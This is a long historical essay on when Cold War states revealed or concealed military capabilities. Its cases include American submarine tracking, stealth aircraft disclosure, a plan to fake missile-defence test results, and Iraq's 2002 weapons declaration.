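American work on missile accuracy and multiple warheads was evidence against these statements. McNamara's 1965 memorandum planned a new version of the Minuteman with several warheads that could fly to separate targets. If all 1,000 missiles carried three, the force would have 3,000 warheads. If better accuracy then cut the number needed for each silo from eight to three, an attack on 650 silos would require only 1,950. The Soviet Union could learn something about both improvements by using radars and ships to watch test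 flights. The extra warheads would also help to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence, which gave McNamara an innocent explanation for them. But he warned in the memorandum that if the Soviet Union combined accurate multiple warheads with a reasonably good missile defence, it would pose a much more severe threat to American retaliation. The United States was developing both. Its navy was also secretly trying to follow Soviet missile submarines, which the silo calculation does not include.

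Targeting plans were the hardest to observe, although Americans often talked about them. The Ann Arbor speech described strikes on Soviet forces, and Shapley confirms that the secret war plan in force by the autumn of 1962 took the same approach. That October, Kennedy threatened a "full retaliatory response" on the Soviet Union if anyone fired a missile from Cuba, which sounded broader than a limited attack on military bases. Schlesinger later wrote that American war plans had always included military targets, so a Soviet officer who assumed this in the 1960s would have been right.

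In the secret memorandum of 1965, which Soviet planners presumably never saw, McNamara told Johnson that even an American first strike could not keep American deaths below some tens of millions if the Soviet Union chose to prevent it. He was not writing for foreign readers, so the second message was sincere, at least as a judgment about what the United States could do. But the memorandum still listed limiting damage as a goal once the ability to retaliate was certain. Washington accepted Soviet retaliation mainly because it could not stop it, and a Soviet planner had to consider what Washington would do if better weapons let it do so.

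### Whether the statements helped

The treaty is the best evidence that the statements changed Soviet thinking. The American argument about defences shocked Kosygin in June 1967, but five years later his government signed an agreement that followed from it. The Soviet diplomat's complaint about Glassboro shows how this change could have happened, if officials in Moscow learned arguments that they could use against their own military. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, later studied Soviet military writings and concluded that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence by the end of the 1960s.

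Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, argued in 1977 that Soviet generals regarded the American theory as naive and still planned to fight and win a nuclear war. The large and increasingly accurate missiles that the Soviet Union deployed in the 1970s support his view, because they were suited to attacking silos, which a state content with retaliation would not need to do.

The two views partly describe different people. Soviet political leaders could accept that neither side would survive a nuclear war while their officers kept planning for one, as American officers also did. The officers had good reason to give more weight to the accuracy of American missiles than to American speeches, because a new secretary of defense could quickly change the policy. Soviet purchases do not show how much the speeches influenced the officers, because planners would have wanted harder silos and quieter submarines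 whether or not they trusted McNamara.

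## American tracking of Soviet missile submarines: when to keep a secret and when to use it

McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union would be able to retaliate after any attack. Meanwhile, the US Navy was learning to follow the submarines that would have carried out part of that retaliation, and it kept its success secret through the 1960s. By the 1980s, its admirals said openly that they would sink Soviet missile submarines in a war, even before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Green and Long use this reversal to test their theory of when a state reveals a clandestine capability.

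### Two conditions for revealing a secret

Long explained the theory in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published it. In a major war, he said, a state simply uses its secret weapons. In a crisis it can reveal one to make the rival back down, but the rival may then repair the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. Lewis also doubted that disclosure would help in a crisis, but because political leaders would seldom take it in. Long thinks disclosure is most useful in a prolonged peacetime competition, because it can influence for years what the rival builds.

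Even then, a state should be willing to reveal only some of its secrets. To judge which ones, Green and Long consider whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the rival could respond.

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival could counter it only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal: CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military commands | Unclear: the first American photographic satellites |
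| State has substitutes | Unclear: one of several software flaws that let spies into the same network | Reveal: American recordings of Soviet air defence radio |

Green and Long use CANOPY WING and the radio recordings as examples. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it happened. The ability to intercept such conversations was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

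The two conditions conflict in the cases of the satellites and the software flaw. The United States had no substitute for its satellites in 1961, but the Soviets could do little to counter them, and the Kennedy administration's NATO briefings were a compromise. A spy agency with several ways into a network can lose one and still get in, but it gains little by revealing a flaw that the rival can repair within days.

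A simple calculation shows how the conditions combine. Suppose a capability would stay useful for ten years if the rival never learned of it. After a disclosure the rival needs T years to cancel it, and the state's other capabilities can do a share r of the same job. Disclosure then costs the state this fraction of what the secret was worth:

(1 − r) × (10 − T) / 10.

If the state has no substitute, it loses 90% of the secret's value when the rival needs one year and 20% when the rival needs eight. If substitutes can replace half of the lost value, the losses fall to 45% and 10%. With or without a substitute, a state that expects a political gain worth 30% of the secret's value should therefore disclose only when the rival needs eight years.

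The calculation counts only countermeasures. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that revealed technology will spread. A rival that cannot counter a capability may still be able to copy it, and so may states that were not the intended audience. Just learning that something is possible can help engineers decide which research is worth funding. A complete formula would include this danger, which could be large even where T is long.

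A state can reduce both dangers by revealing less. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that Green and Long use the word "capability" for machines, when it properly means the ability to do something. A navy could let rivals know it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how its missile and sensors work. Holmes concludes that states need not choose strictly between concealing and revealing. But the technical details are often what would convince a sceptical rival.

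### How the Navy found Soviet submarines

The first Soviet nuclear submarines were very loud. Cote (2000) explains in *The Third Battle*, a history of American submarine hunting, that each had two fast-turning propellers that churned the water noisily and a double hull that added noise as water flowed past it. The turbines and propellers also gave off steady tones, which were especially useful to the Americans because a listener who knows the frequency can pick out even a faint steady tone from the random noise of the sea.

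The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines through the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. The original arrays had 40 microphones spaced along 1,000 feet of cable. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green (2015), explains why they could pick up distant sounds. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends back towards the layer where it travels slowest, so it can stay in that layer for hundreds of miles and remain clear. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, on the far side of the Atlantic.

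SOSUS gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine. Patrol aircraft could narrow it down by dropping floating microphones. An American attack submarine, built to hunt other vessels, could also find the Soviet submarine and follow close behind, where the Soviet crew had the most trouble hearing it.

The missiles on the early Hotel and Yankee classes had a short range, so submarines from the Soviet Union's northern bases had to pass through the gap before they could reach American targets. Cote writes that American submarines could intercept them there and follow some of them for an entire patrol. If an American crew lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again. American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

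### Why the Navy kept quiet

In the 1960s both of Green and Long's conditions favoured secrecy. Long told International Security that Washington expected tracking to give it very good warning of a major war, and that it had few other ways to get such warning. A sudden mass departure of Soviet submarines would have suggested that Moscow was preparing to attack.

American officials also thought that the Soviet Union could fix the problem by making its submarines quieter. In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, told Congress that there was "no real magic" in how the United States had quieted its own. Engineers had gone through the machinery piece by piece, looking at how each part was mounted and how its sound escaped into the water. Morse said yes when asked whether the Soviets would do the same some day.

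The navy protected its secret by limiting how crews used SOSUS. According to Cote, forces following up a SOSUS detection only listened, because a Soviet crew that heard a sonar pulse would have known they had been found. Many training exercises used friendly or neutral ships as targets. Diesel trawlers were popular because they sounded like a diesel submarine running its engines just below the surface. Holmes warns that a force that never practises with a secret weapon may use it badly in war. Using trawlers as targets let crews practise without revealing their abilities to the Soviets.

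However, the secrecy was never complete. Rear Admiral Hooper, who directed the navy's anti-submarine research, told a congressional committee in 1964 that the United States already had a very good ability to counter submarines. Officials had also said before 1965 that the United States would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war, according to *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986). That study was done by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute that worked for the navy. The navy was hiding its methods and how well they worked, which is closer to Holmes's partial disclosure than to complete concealment.

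### The Walker spy ring and the Soviet retreat

The Soviet Union learned how vulnerable its submarines were from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who, with help from others in the navy, sold it secrets from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Long told International Security that Washington took a while to work out what had happened, and that the American public did not learn what the Soviets had learned. For some of that time, the navy was keeping the vulnerability secret from Americans even though the Soviets already knew about it.

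Long admits that he and Green never found a satisfactory way for their theory to account for a state's ability to keep secrets. This omission is serious because a government that expects a spy to give a secret away within a few years loses less by revealing it first, and can at least choose when to reveal it and to whom.

According to Long, the Soviets responded by redesigning their missile submarine force at enormous expense. The Delta class, which entered service in the early 1970s, carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, so it could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect it in these waters, which Western analysts called bastions. The bastions were too shallow for the layer that carried sound to distant SOSUS arrays.

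Walker's spying probably does not explain the whole change. The first Delta entered service only about five years after he began spying, and designing a new submarine and missile usually takes longer. Another reason, Holmes suggests, is that the Soviet navy had always preferred defence and longer-range missiles let it follow that preference. Walker's information may have confirmed a decision Soviet planners had already made, or led them to build more Deltas and guard them more heavily.

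The Soviets were much slower to make their submarines quiet. Cote writes that the generation they began deploying in 1968, which included the Yankee, was still easy to hear, and that by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. American officials had feared that Soviet engineering would improve quickly, but the Soviets first protected their submarines by keeping them in home waters. A government estimating T in the formula may misjudge both which countermeasure the rival will choose and how long it will take.

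The United States then had to find ways to track submarines inside the bastions. American crews could still follow a Delta if they picked it up as it left port. The navy also built ships that towed long lines of microphones, and it built sensors that it could quickly place on the seabed near the bastions. It reportedly learned how patrols worked by tapping Soviet naval cables under the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

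*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, as saying that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew which were in port and which were at sea. He felt confident that it could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at short notice. This is one commander's recollection, and the navy never tested that ability in war.

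### From hints to open threats

Perse studied what American officials said from 1970 to 1985 about attacking Soviet missile submarines. He surveyed congressional hearings, Congressional Budget Office reports, the defense secretaries' annual reports, and the arms control impact statements in which the government assessed its own weapons programmes. He looked for statements consistent with an intention to attack the submarines, and then considered how Soviet readers probably interpreted those statements.

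Most of the early statements were indirect. In 1976 Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who directed the navy's anti-submarine programmes, said the navy would not be able to tell missile submarines from attack submarines in a war. The following year another admiral called all enemy submarines "fair game". In 1979 Admiral Thomas Hayward, then head of the navy, said the Soviets must understand that their forces would have no sanctuaries. Perse also includes a 1982 advertisement in which a computer company promoted its sonar equipment with pictures of Soviet submarines, most of them missile boats.

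In its arms control impact statement for 1980, the Carter administration denied that the United States was developing the ability to attack missile submarines. In the statement for 1981, it renounced only a disarming first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, including submarines. The Reagan administration repeated this promise in its first statement and dropped it from the next.

Officials then became much more explicit. In March 1982 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the ability to destroy Soviet missile submarines, at sea or in port, was important for ending a nuclear war. In 1985 Admiral James Watkins, Hayward's successor, visited an attack submarine operating under the Arctic ice, and a navy official told the *New York Times* that the navy had made sure the news got out. In January 1986 Watkins set out the navy's Maritime Strategy in the journal *Proceedings*. He wrote that American forces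 would attack Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, to shift the nuclear balance and make escalation less attractive to Moscow.

The navy also wanted to influence how the Soviets used their other submarines. Lehman said in 1984 that American forces should push north and make the Soviets use their attack submarines to protect their missile submarines. An attack submarine guarding a bastion could not sink ships carrying American troops to Europe. This plan depended on understanding what Soviet leaders wanted to protect. *Sea power rivalry* (Huckabey, 2018) shows that American experts argued for years over whether the Soviet navy was mainly offensive or defensive. Those who had concluded from Soviet writings that the missile submarines would stay in bastions saw their view confirmed in the Maritime Strategy.

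Long told International Security that the navy spoke more openly because it had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, even if they learned a lot about American tracking. A former official told him and Green that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning the military and industrial strength of the United States, and convince them that it was too high to climb.

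Cote's history gives reason to doubt this confidence. He dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s and writes that the end of the Cold War saved the Americans from a much harder contest. The older submarines were still noisy, so tracking would have remained useful for years. But the Soviets were overcoming their main weakness, noise, just as the U.S. Navy was speaking most openly about exploiting it.

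Perse concluded that the Soviets had strong reasons to believe their missile submarines were targets. In a covering memorandum, his colleague Bradford Dismukes wrote that the statements since 1970 would have led "a reasonable analyst" to that conclusion, and that Watkins's article almost certainly did not surprise Moscow.

Perse's study is persuasive about what Soviet analysts could have inferred, but it has no Soviet sources to show what they did infer. He was also looking for statements that pointed to one conclusion. He thought Soviet readers would find the Carter administration's denials implausible, and he treated official silence as a further hint. Many of the statements he quotes show only that the navy wanted to attack missile submarines, and an analyst in Moscow would still have needed evidence that it could find them. The study also complicates Green and Long's account, because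 officials had been hinting at such attacks throughout the 1970s. In the 1980s they began to speak of them plainly and draw attention to them.

### CANOPY WING

During the same years, the United States allegedly kept a different threat to Soviet nuclear forces secret. Green and Long cite East German intelligence sources for the claim that in the early 1980s the United States developed CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme to interfere with Soviet military commands, including control of nuclear weapons. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes what seems to be the same discovery, without naming it, as a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the Americans stop orders from reaching missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Americans then looked for similar flaws and recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers, which they could use in a war to give Soviet pilots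 false instructions.

Green and Long think concealment was the obvious choice because the programme offered a large advantage in war and the Soviets could repair their communications far more easily than they could replace a fleet of submarines. They may have made such repairs for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Washington also had a reason for silence that the theory leaves out. If Soviet leaders had learned that their orders might not get through, they might have allowed local commanders to launch without orders, which would have risked accidental war.

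If the East German account is accurate, however, this secret had also leaked, to a Soviet ally. East German intelligence may then have told Moscow about the flaw, which would explain the later Soviet repair, though Soviet engineers could also have found the flaw themselves.

### Whether the message reached Moscow

The best evidence that Soviet leaders believed in the American threat is the effort they put into protecting their submarines. They built the Typhoon, a missile submarine that could break through Arctic ice. According to the head of American naval intelligence, their forces used a 1984 exercise to practise controlling the approaches to the Soviet Union and protecting missile submarines. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* follows Cote in taking Soviet behaviour as a sign that Moscow considered the threat significant.

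But the Soviets began moving their missile submarines to bastions in the 1970s, before the most explicit American statements. Those statements may have encouraged the Soviets to keep more forces there, but they cannot have caused the original move.

Walker's spying makes the effect of the statements even harder to isolate. Until 1985 Soviet intelligence could compare American admirals' public statements with the US Navy's secret messages. This probably made the public claims more believable, much as stolen photographs of missile sites could have supported Gilpatric's speech, but it also meant that Moscow learned less from them. The Soviets could still learn from the statements that Washington was now willing to threaten their submarines openly, whatever it had said in the 1960s about accepting Soviet retaliation.

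A critic of the Maritime Strategy interviewed in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* thinks the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy would do, and probably had good intelligence from Walker. The critic feared the strategy would make a war more likely to escalate. Soviet leaders losing missile submarines in a conventional war might have decided to fire the remaining missiles while they still could.

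Long judges the disclosures of the 1980s "fairly effective", but the official he quotes was describing what Washington hoped to achieve. The critic knew of no thorough study of Soviet archives that could show whether the threat deterred Moscow. Without one, it is unclear whether the admirals' statements changed Soviet plans any more than Walker's information already had.

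## Stealth aircraft and missile defence: partial and misleading disclosure in the 1980s

A state can let a rival see what a weapon does while hiding or misrepresenting how it works. Green and Long suggest this as a way round the US Navy's problem with submarine tracking, where proving the capability might have shown Soviet engineers how to counter it. They think the United States managed this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar. The US Army's bolder plan for missile defence was to fake the weapon's effect itself.

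### Why stealth could be announced

A radar sends out radio waves and detects an aircraft by the echo. Engineers describe the strength of the echo by the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ. The greatest distance R at which a given radar can detect the aircraft depends on the fourth root of that number:

R = k × σ^(1/4),

where k depends on the radar. If designers cut σ to a ten-thousandth of its old value, R falls to a tenth. A radar that could detect an ordinary bomber at 300 kilometres would detect the new one at 30, and to get the old range back through transmitting power alone, the defender would need 10,000 times as much.

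American officials could say that an aircraft was hard to detect without giving Soviet engineers much help in designing a countermeasure. For that, the engineers would want to know which shapes and coatings reduced the radar echo, and from which angles and at which radio frequencies the aircraft was still easy to detect.

### From secret research to public display

In the summer of 1974 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied how NATO aircraft would fare against Soviet-style air defences, which had inflicted heavy losses in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The Pentagon's research agency then asked whether anyone could build an aircraft that radar would miss. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study of when to reveal weapons, Lockheed won the contract for two test aircraft in April 1976. Crews flew them against various radars, including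 real Soviet equipment, which could barely detect them. In November 1978 the Air Force began a programme to build the F-117, a small attack aircraft.

Stealth research began openly, and the government classified it later. In June 1975 *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, reported that three companies had funding to design an aircraft that could evade radar. It later reported the competition, Lockheed's contract and the first flights. Soviet readers therefore knew of the idea five years before any official announced it.

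| Date | What became public | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| From June 1975 | Press reports of research and test flights | Details of the design and the test results |
| 22 August 1980 | Defense Secretary Harold Brown announces the technology | The F-117 programme |
| October 1981 | The Air Force names Northrop as builder of a stealth bomber | The bomber's shape and performance |
| June 1986 | The overall cost of the bomber, by then called the B-2 | Its shape and performance |
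| 10 November 1988 | The existence of the F-117, five years after it entered service | How visible it was to each kind of radar |
| 22 November 1988 | The B-2 itself, at a public display | The same |

Brown said in 1980 that the new technology "alters the military balance significantly". The announcement shocked the programme's managers and came during a presidential election campaign. President Carter had cancelled the B-1, a conventional bomber, in 1977, and his opponents accused him of neglecting defence. News of something better than the B-1 gave him a convenient answer to them, and the Reagan administration later accused Carter's of revealing a secret for political gain.

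The charge is probably fair, but the administration also had other reasons. Work on stealth was one of its grounds for cancelling the B-1, so it was revealing a real part of its case for that decision. The F-117 was also about two years from deployment and would soon need budgets too large to hide. In 1988, the Reagan administration waited until two days after the election to unveil the aircraft.

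A Soviet analyst could discount what Brown said because of the election, much as he could discount Gilpatric because of Kennedy's troubles over Berlin. But Brown's claim agreed with five years of press reports, and Soviet intelligence was looking for more information. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes, an electronics firm, had sold the Soviet Union information about the bomber's radar. In 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer on a charge of trying to sell B-2 secrets.

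Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2. Secrecy also kept the F-117 out of the American bombing of Libya in April 1986, according to the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the aircraft. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that the F-117 existed, Rich writes.

### False information for Soviet intelligence

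In the early 1980s French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, a set of documents showing which Western technologies the KGB was trying to collect. Green and Long repeat an allegation that American officials used it to feed the Soviets false information. One of the deception's chief planners at the CIA claims that the Pentagon "introduced misleading information" about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. In 1986, possibly thanks to the dossier, a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth.

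The claim about stealth therefore rests largely on the account of a participant who had an interest in the operation's reputation and cites unclassified sources instead of his own files. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) gives it some support. That March 1986 item summarised an *Aviation Week* report, based on officials involved, that the Pentagon and CIA were running a disinformation programme covering 15 to 20 projects, including the stealth fighter and bomber. Neither account shows which false documents reached Moscow or whether anyone there believed them. Green and Long infer that the material was probably accurate enough to convince the Soviets that stealth was real, but too misleading to help them defeat it.

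By printing the story, *Aviation Week* also warned Soviet intelligence that the documents it had stolen might be false. That may have suited the Pentagon, because Soviet engineers who doubted many of the documents would have had to test all of them.

In 1988 the CIA reported that what the Soviets knew about stealth had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research, but that it had "no evidence" of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Green and Long take this as a sign that partial disclosure had done the United States little harm. It is weaker evidence that the deception worked, because American intelligence had already identified other reasons for the Soviet delay. An August 1985 estimate predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years because of limited sensors and data processing, the huge cost of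 re-equipping the air defences, a lack of good facilities for measuring radar echoes, and slow development. On that forecast, the CIA would have found no working system in 1988 even if every stolen document had been genuine.

American officials could make such forecasts partly because Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985 and could report on Soviet radar research. Not everyone accepts his importance, and Mahnken cites one sceptical study of the case.

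The F-117 flew extensively in the Gulf War of 1991, its first large test. In 1999 Serbian gunners shot one down with an old Soviet-designed missile. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, adaptation and poor American planning. Serbia reportedly passed pieces of the wreck to Russia.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Until the 1980s, American missile defences relied on nuclear warheads, because interceptors could not reliably get close enough to destroy their targets without them. In the late 1970s the Army began preparing the Homing Overlay Experiment, an attempt to destroy a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, by hitting it. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by Army historians, explains the procedure. A rocket launched a dummy re-entry vehicle from California towards Kwajalein Atoll, some 4,500 miles away in the Pacific. About 20 minutes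 later, after radar on the atoll had picked up the target, the Army fired the interceptor. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor used an infrared sensor to find the target's heat and a computer to steer towards it. Just before impact it opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to widen its reach.

The Army flew four interceptor tests between February 1983 and June 1984. The first three interceptors missed, but on 10 June 1984 the fourth struck its target more than 100 nautical miles up, at a combined speed of over four miles a second. By then President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a much larger effort to defend the country against missiles, and the hit seemed to show that such a defence might work.

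Nine years later, four unnamed former officials told the *New York Times* that the project had rigged the fourth test as part of a programme to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. They alleged that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. Other former officials denied this on the record. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, Frank Gaffney, who had worked in Reagan's Pentagon, said that the interceptor carried no receiver that could have detected a beacon. Weinberger said there had been no reason to deceive, since Moscow "knew what we were doing".

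The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, examined the records and found that both sides were partly wrong. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American missile defence. According to Mahnken, the target would be blown up if the interceptor passed close enough. The plan was in force for the first two tests but had no effect on either. GAO found that the Pentagon dropped it before the third, whereas Mahnken writes that it was still in force then and that all three interceptors missed by too much for it to work. GAO's version is safer because Mahnken relies on its report.

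GAO concluded that in the fourth test the interceptor had found the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by collision, not with an explosive. Some hardware from the deception plan was still on board but did not interfere. The range used a beacon to track the target for safety, but the interceptor had no receiver for it, as Gaffney had said.

GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and it concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the test. That conclusion is generous, because according to the report, by Spencer, Walter and colleagues, the experiment was meant to hit a target "representative of Soviet reentry vehicles". The fourth test proved that one object could be steered into another at very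 high speed, but a senator who did not know about the enhancement could not judge how likely the sensor was to find an ordinary Soviet warhead.

### Misleading one's own side

Congress learned of the deception plan only years later. If either of the first two interceptors had passed near its target, the explosion would have convinced American legislators as well as Soviet observers that it had hit, and Congress would have voted on missile defence funding with that false belief. One officer quoted by the *New York Times* said that the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that people had used it improperly. GAO did not find that anyone had done so. But the plan inherently risked misleading Congress, because the Pentagon could hardly announce a hit to deceive Moscow while telling the Senate that the interceptor had missed.

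The Pentagon could have told a few senior members of Congress in secret, but any of them might have leaked the information, and they would have had to sit through hearings in which colleagues praised a false result. The Independent pointed out that, if the allegations were true, NATO allies such as Britain had also been misled. Secrecy about stealth aircraft caused a milder dispute with Congress. Members complained that the Pentagon was using classification to shield the B-2 from scrutiny, and the Air Force released the bomber's cost in response.

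Deception also reduces the value of later, honest tests. Suppose Soviet analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that American interceptors work. A working interceptor would hit in 80 per cent of tests, and a poor one would hit by luck in 10 per cent. If the analysts trust what they see, one hit should raise their estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77 per cent.

If they instead believe that the Americans would disguise half of all misses as hits, a working interceptor would appear to hit 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 55 per cent. An apparent hit would then raise their estimate only to 41 per cent. The genuine hit of June 1984 would have been much less persuasive to anyone in Moscow who had learned of the plan for the earlier tests.

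The Pentagon saw this risk. Mahnken writes that it ended the plan partly because Soviet discovery of a bluff would have damaged the general belief in American technological superiority, which mattered more than a single faked test. After two misses, the system was also hard to present as reliable. The deception was difficult to manage and took people away from other work.

### Mahnken's account of selective disclosure

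Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, sorts weapons programmes by how governments handle information about them. A government announces a standard programme when it starts, as with the B-1, and the rival learns more at each stage. It hides a classified programme, or the programme's main features, to delay the rival's response, and must later decide when to reveal it. The F-117 entered service in secret in October 1983, became public in 1988, first saw combat in Panama in 1989, and fell into foreign hands when one was lost over Serbia in 1999. Mahnken calls it selective disclosure when a government reveals a weapon because it wants the rival to react.

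The reaction Mahnken has in mind is often spending. In the bargaining example with the secret weapon, a countermeasure was a loss to the state that revealed the weapon. Mahnken points out that a countermeasure also costs the rival money, and a state may be glad to provoke one that is expensive and does little good. It can do so even with a weapon that is nearly obsolete or that it does not intend to deploy.

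He proposes five considerations for deciding what to reveal:

- how much the rival thinks the weapon would change the military balance;
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to respond;
- how quickly the rival could counter the weapon;
- how much effort that would take;
- how soon the revealing state could follow with something better.

The third and fifth resemble Green and Long's two conditions. The second is new, and it explains why bombers were such promising subjects for disclosure. The Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, and air defence still took about 15 per cent of its military budget after ICBMs arrived. An organisation of that size would probably respond to a new bomber by asking for more radars. Stealth also does well on the other tests, since the Soviets cared greatly about defending their territory, American intelligence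 expected them to need a decade to develop a counter, and the B-2 was following the F-117.

Missile defence was less suited to deliberate disclosure than stealth aircraft. It mattered to Soviet leaders, but the United States was years from having a system it could deploy, so American officials had no next step ready if Moscow challenged their claims.

In a shorter article of the same name, Mahnken (2021) describes the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. That motive is hard to accept because his longer study attributes the 1980 announcement to an election and a growing budget, and the timing of the 1988 unveiling to another election. Weinberger did argue in 1987 that stealth would make much of the Soviet air defence system obsolete, so the idea of imposing costs by building the aircraft was current, but this doesn't show that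 the government timed their unveiling for that purpose.

### Did disclosure make Moscow spend?

Public estimates of Soviet air defence spending in these years are few and come from advocates or second-hand sources. None isolates the effect of a disclosure on that spending.

| Soviet reaction | Source | Could disclosure have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development of the MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile | Mahnken | Yes, in part: they answered fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service |
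| More than $120 billion spent on strategic air defence | Weinberger, reporting to Congress in 1987 | Very little of it by the stealth announcements, since the spending began decades earlier |
| Air defence budget growing by 8 per cent a year after the F-117's deployment | Peter Westwick, a historian of stealth whom Mahnken cites | Not by the unveiling of 1988; possibly by Brown's announcement |
| Alarm at SDI | Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador in Washington | Yes, by Reagan's public statement |

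Weinberger attributed the $120 billion to the ability of American bombers to enter Soviet airspace. He gave the figure in a report asking Congress for money, and converting Soviet military budgets into dollars took a good deal of guesswork. Even if he was right, ordinary bombers such as the B-52 had prompted most of the spending.

Westwick's figure fits the period better. Growth of 8 per cent a year would have raised the budget by 47 per cent in five years. But the F-117 was still officially secret throughout those years, so if its deployment caused the increase, Soviet leaders must have learned of it from spies or the press. They also had to prepare for new cruise missiles and the B-1, which Reagan had revived in 1981, both of which the United States was building openly. The effect on spending also depends on what the Soviets would have spent otherwise. If the budget would have grown by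 5 per cent a year anyway, the extra spending in the fifth year comes to about a fifth of the original budget. If it was already growing by 8 per cent, there was no extra spending.

The Soviet MiG-25 and SA-5 are better evidence that a visible programme can provoke a wasteful response. Both were very expensive and badly suited to countering the low-flying bombers that the United States actually fielded. The United States had not planned this, however, since it had intended to build some of the high-altitude aircraft and later decided not to.

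The former officials who alleged missile defence fraud in 1993 also said that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars, but they offered no Soviet evidence. *A Credible Defense* (1993), a Christian Science Monitor editorial written before GAO reported, said the American build-up as a whole had undoubtedly pushed Moscow into spending it could not sustain. However, the Soviet economy was in trouble before SDI existed. Thomson (2000), in the online discussion *NMD test fails!*, recalls that many people at the CIA could see this in the early 1980s, though none knew where it would lead. He says he helped draft the American assessment of possible Soviet responses to SDI, but his posts are informal recollections.

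Dobrynin, quoted by Mahnken, wrote that Soviet leaders "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". They respected American technology, and SDI highlighted how far the Soviet Union lagged in computers and microelectronics. His recollection is good evidence that Moscow took the programme seriously, but it concerns a statement Reagan made in March 1983, more than a year before the Army's first successful test interception.

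## Iraq before the 2003 war: revealing weakness and not being believed

Iraq disclosed a weakness and was not believed, whereas Soviet leaders had taken seriously an American missile defence that did not yet exist. In December 2002 Iraq told the United Nations that it had no stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The statement was true as far as anyone has since found, but the American and British governments rejected it and invaded three months later.

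A state can prove that it has a missile by launching one, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it has none, because weapons could be hidden wherever inspectors have not looked. Iraq had also made its disarmament much harder to prove by destroying its weapons without witnesses and then lying about them for years.

### Secret destruction and late admissions

Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for letting Iraq export oil again. Iraq had to declare its weapons. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the declarations and oversee the weapons' destruction.

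Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the invasion, reported that Iraq at first hid weapons and that inspectors soon caught it cheating (Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, 2004). Saddam Hussein then decided to eliminate the existing stocks during the summer of 1991, so that he could claim compliance and get the sanctions lifted. But the Iraqis did much of this in secret, kept some production equipment that they could pass off as civilian, and admitted nothing about biological weapons. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) records that Saddam, by then a prisoner, acknowledged that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

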